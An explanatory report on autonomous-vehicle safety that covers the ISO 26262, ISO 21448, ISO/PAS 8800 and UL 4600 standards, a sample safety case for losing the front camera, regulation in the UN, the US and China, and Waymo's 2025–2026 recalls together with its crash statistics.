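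Under ISO 26262, the manufacturer first rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and whether a person could still prevent it. In a driverless vehicle nobody can step in, so the last rating is usually the worst possible. The three ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. For level D, random hardware failures that violate the safety goal should occur less than once in 100 million hours. A camera and a lidar can jointly meet this requirement only if the manufacturer shows that they are sufficiently independent, which raises the common-cause problem again.

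Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer identifies the conditions that trigger dangerous errors, such as low sun, and tests the system in them. It also uses varied road driving and simulation to search for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of yet. It then compares the remaining risk with a limit that it has set and justified itself.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to trained models. (ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard.) Because a network has no complete specification, much of the focus is on the data. A developer might have to show that the training set contains enough people in dark clothing at dusk, that the labels are correct and that the test set is separate. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the period after release, when road conditions may gradually diverge from the training data.

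UL 4600 calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many things the argument has to address and calls for an independent assessor to look for gaps. It also calls for field measurements that would show whether an assumption in the argument is wrong. For example, a developer who assumed that the front camera fails once every 200,000 miles would have to keep counting failures in the field to check that rate.

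None of the four gives a maximum miss rate for pedestrians. A manufacturer can follow all four and still set its own limit too high, so a statement that a vehicle "complies" is weak evidence of safety without the supporting argument and numbers.

### A fragment of a safety case

A developer might claim that if a vehicle loses its front camera while driving at up to 50 km/h on a city street, it will reach a minimal risk condition without an unacceptable rise in collision risk. This claim depends on four narrower ones.

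| Narrower claim | Evidence | What could make the evidence misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle notices the loss within 0.3 seconds | Tests with disconnected, frozen, smeared and blinded cameras | The real damage looks different |
| The other sensors still detect people early enough | Replay of recorded drives without the front camera, scored by distance | The recordings contain few people in the dark |
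| The vehicle slows to suit its remaining range and does not enter junctions with traffic lights | Simulation and test-track runs with the camera switched off at random moments | The loss occurs when the vehicle is already in the junction |
| The cause of the loss leaves the other sensors working | Analysis of shared power, switches and clocks, then tests that cut each one | An undocumented shared part, or slush over the whole front |

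The evidence for the second claim must come from the exact fusion model in the vehicle, because several of the models discussed earlier score far worse without camera data than a detector built for lidar alone. A developer can collect a lot of this evidence by removing the camera data from every recorded drive.

Detecting the loss of a camera is the weakest step, because the other responses begin only after the vehicle has detected it. A smear the size of a distant pedestrian is hard to detect, unlike a cut cable, and tests can cover only the kinds of smear that somebody thought of. Suppose cameras degrade seriously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 per cent of cases. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would then have three cases a day, and the monitor would miss one about every 33 days. If the monitor misses half of them, as the estimate for production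 lane-keeping systems suggests is possible, the fleet would have an undetected loss more than once a day.

The developer could narrow the claim to complete loss, which the tests support well. Partial loss would then need its own claim, perhaps based on a lidar detector that runs all the time and so doesn't depend on the vehicle detecting the loss.

### What regulators require

The UN is making the safety case a legal requirement. Its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026, and the parent forum, WP.29, scheduled a vote for June. A new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after the vote, so this one could not have been in force by the start of December 2026. The draft requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and a safety case, pass track and road tests, and report on their vehicles in use.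 A parallel draft covers countries such as the United States and China, which do not take part in the UN's system of mutual approvals and would have to write the rules into their own law.

The US federal government does not approve automated driving before a vehicle goes on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against safety standards that mostly concern physical equipment. The federal regulator, NHTSA, then relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls, as in its inquiry into Tesla's visibility warnings. States decide who may operate driverless vehicles, and California's motor vehicle department can restrict a permit immediately if it sees a danger.

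China approves vehicles before use, but only a few at a time so far. In December 2025 its industry ministry gave the first permits to two Level 3 cars, one for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and one for specified roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Driverless taxis operate under local permits. The ministry has been preparing a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems.

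The American approach lets companies deploy faster, but it also means that much of the evidence of a design's weaknesses comes from use on public roads, as Waymo's recalls illustrate.

### Waymo's recalls

In spring 2026, Waymo's vehicles repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains the company's own account, vehicles drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix six times in April. On May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving and, by June 29, had updated the software on all affected vehicles.

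The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo changed its software on November 6 to reduce the vehicles' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but three more vehicles entered a coned-off lane on November 9. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. It filed a recall on November 19 without a permanent remedy. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

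Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, which concerns people who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it. A Waymo vehicle followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo completed the software update for this problem on November 6, before it filed the recall.

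In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its vehicles had passed stopped school buses. NHTSA also opened a query into that remedy, three days before those closed-lane incidents of November 9. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

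This shows that the update did not eliminate the problem. It does not show that the update had no effect, because the period after it is much longer. If the earlier incidents cover three months of school and the later ones eight and a half, an update that halved the rate would still leave 59 per cent of the incidents in the later period, and more if the fleet had grown. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

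The vehicle counts differ because the actions cover a growing fleet at different times. The count of 3,871 for the construction-zone recall comes from the filing, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives 3,067 for the school-bus recall. Rivers reports the November figure of 4,488 and understands both recalls to cover the entire fleet. The school-bus query covers 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the recall it reviews, perhaps because Waymo has since retired some older cars.

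| Recall | Vehicles | What the vehicle did | Where the failure seems to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or began to stop, then drove on too early | Decision |
| Construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway lanes at speed | Interpretation, decision or both |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | The same, after the June update | Interpretation and decision |
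| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped after losing sight of an officer | Probably memory and decision |

### Sensing or decision?

The descriptions of these failures do not attribute them to a broken or blinded sensor. In the construction zones, according to the July filing, the software failed to recognize the zone, was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The remedy addressed both causes and made the vehicle slow down when it detected a possible construction zone. For November, Wilkins quotes a similar pair of faults, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

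Failing to recognize a closed lane is a perception error in the broad sense, because perception has to determine which space is free. But a lidar may return clean points from every cone while the software treats the gap between two cones as open road. Another sensor would measure the same cones again, and the software would still have to infer that a row of cones closes the lane.

The school-bus failure looks like a decision error, because the vehicles had evidently detected the bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), they were already stopped or stopping for it, then set off before it had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar failure on flooded roads, where the vehicle may detect a lane too flooded to drive through and slow down, but not stop.

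The collision involving the officer is less clear-cut. The obstruction limited what the vehicle could sense, but a human driver would have remembered the instruction. Trackers already retain a pedestrian's track through missed frames, and a vehicle needs to retain a hand signal in the same way.

Such failures are a good reason to use outcome-based tests, because a vehicle could have every one of these incidents even if its detector scored perfectly on cones, buses and police officers. A simulated lane closure, with the cones at varied spacing and a slow lorry in the open lane, would test whether the vehicle stays out of the closed lane. The developer should also keep every past incident as a permanent test, but replaying old incidents isn't enough, because an update can fix the recorded cases and fail on slightly different ones.

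### How the recalls fit with the crash statistics

Waymo says its vehicles are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure from September 2026 that Rivers repeats. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. For example, if human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 5, Waymo's true average over that distance could be as high as 10.5 at 95 per cent confidence, still 89 per cent fewer than human drivers.

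It is harder to judge whether the comparison is fair, because Waymo made it itself and the result depends on matching the human figures to the same cities, road types and hours. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. Federal crash reports can't resolve this, because they don't include the distance driven. Nascimento and colleagues, who used those reports to choose their junction scenario, warn that the counts cannot be read as rates of risk. Still, even a considerable mismatch would leave Waymo with a large advantage, so it's reasonable to conclude that its vehicles have so far had far fewer serious crashes than typical drivers would have had on the same streets.

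The recalls are consistent with this. A vehicle that passes a school bus harms nobody unless a child is crossing, and one that enters a closed lane may leave it before reaching the workers. Such errors can go on for months without changing the crash rate. The eleven closed-lane incidents without a collision are weak evidence that such incidents are safe, because the chance of a collision in each could be as high as 24 per cent at 95 per cent confidence (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

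An average over all driving also doesn't show who bears the risk. Road workers are a tiny share of the people a robotaxi passes, so a serious danger to them would barely affect the average. Without waiting for the crash rate to change, a spokesperson for California's motor vehicle department, quoted by Rivers, called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because its vehicles kept entering active construction zones.
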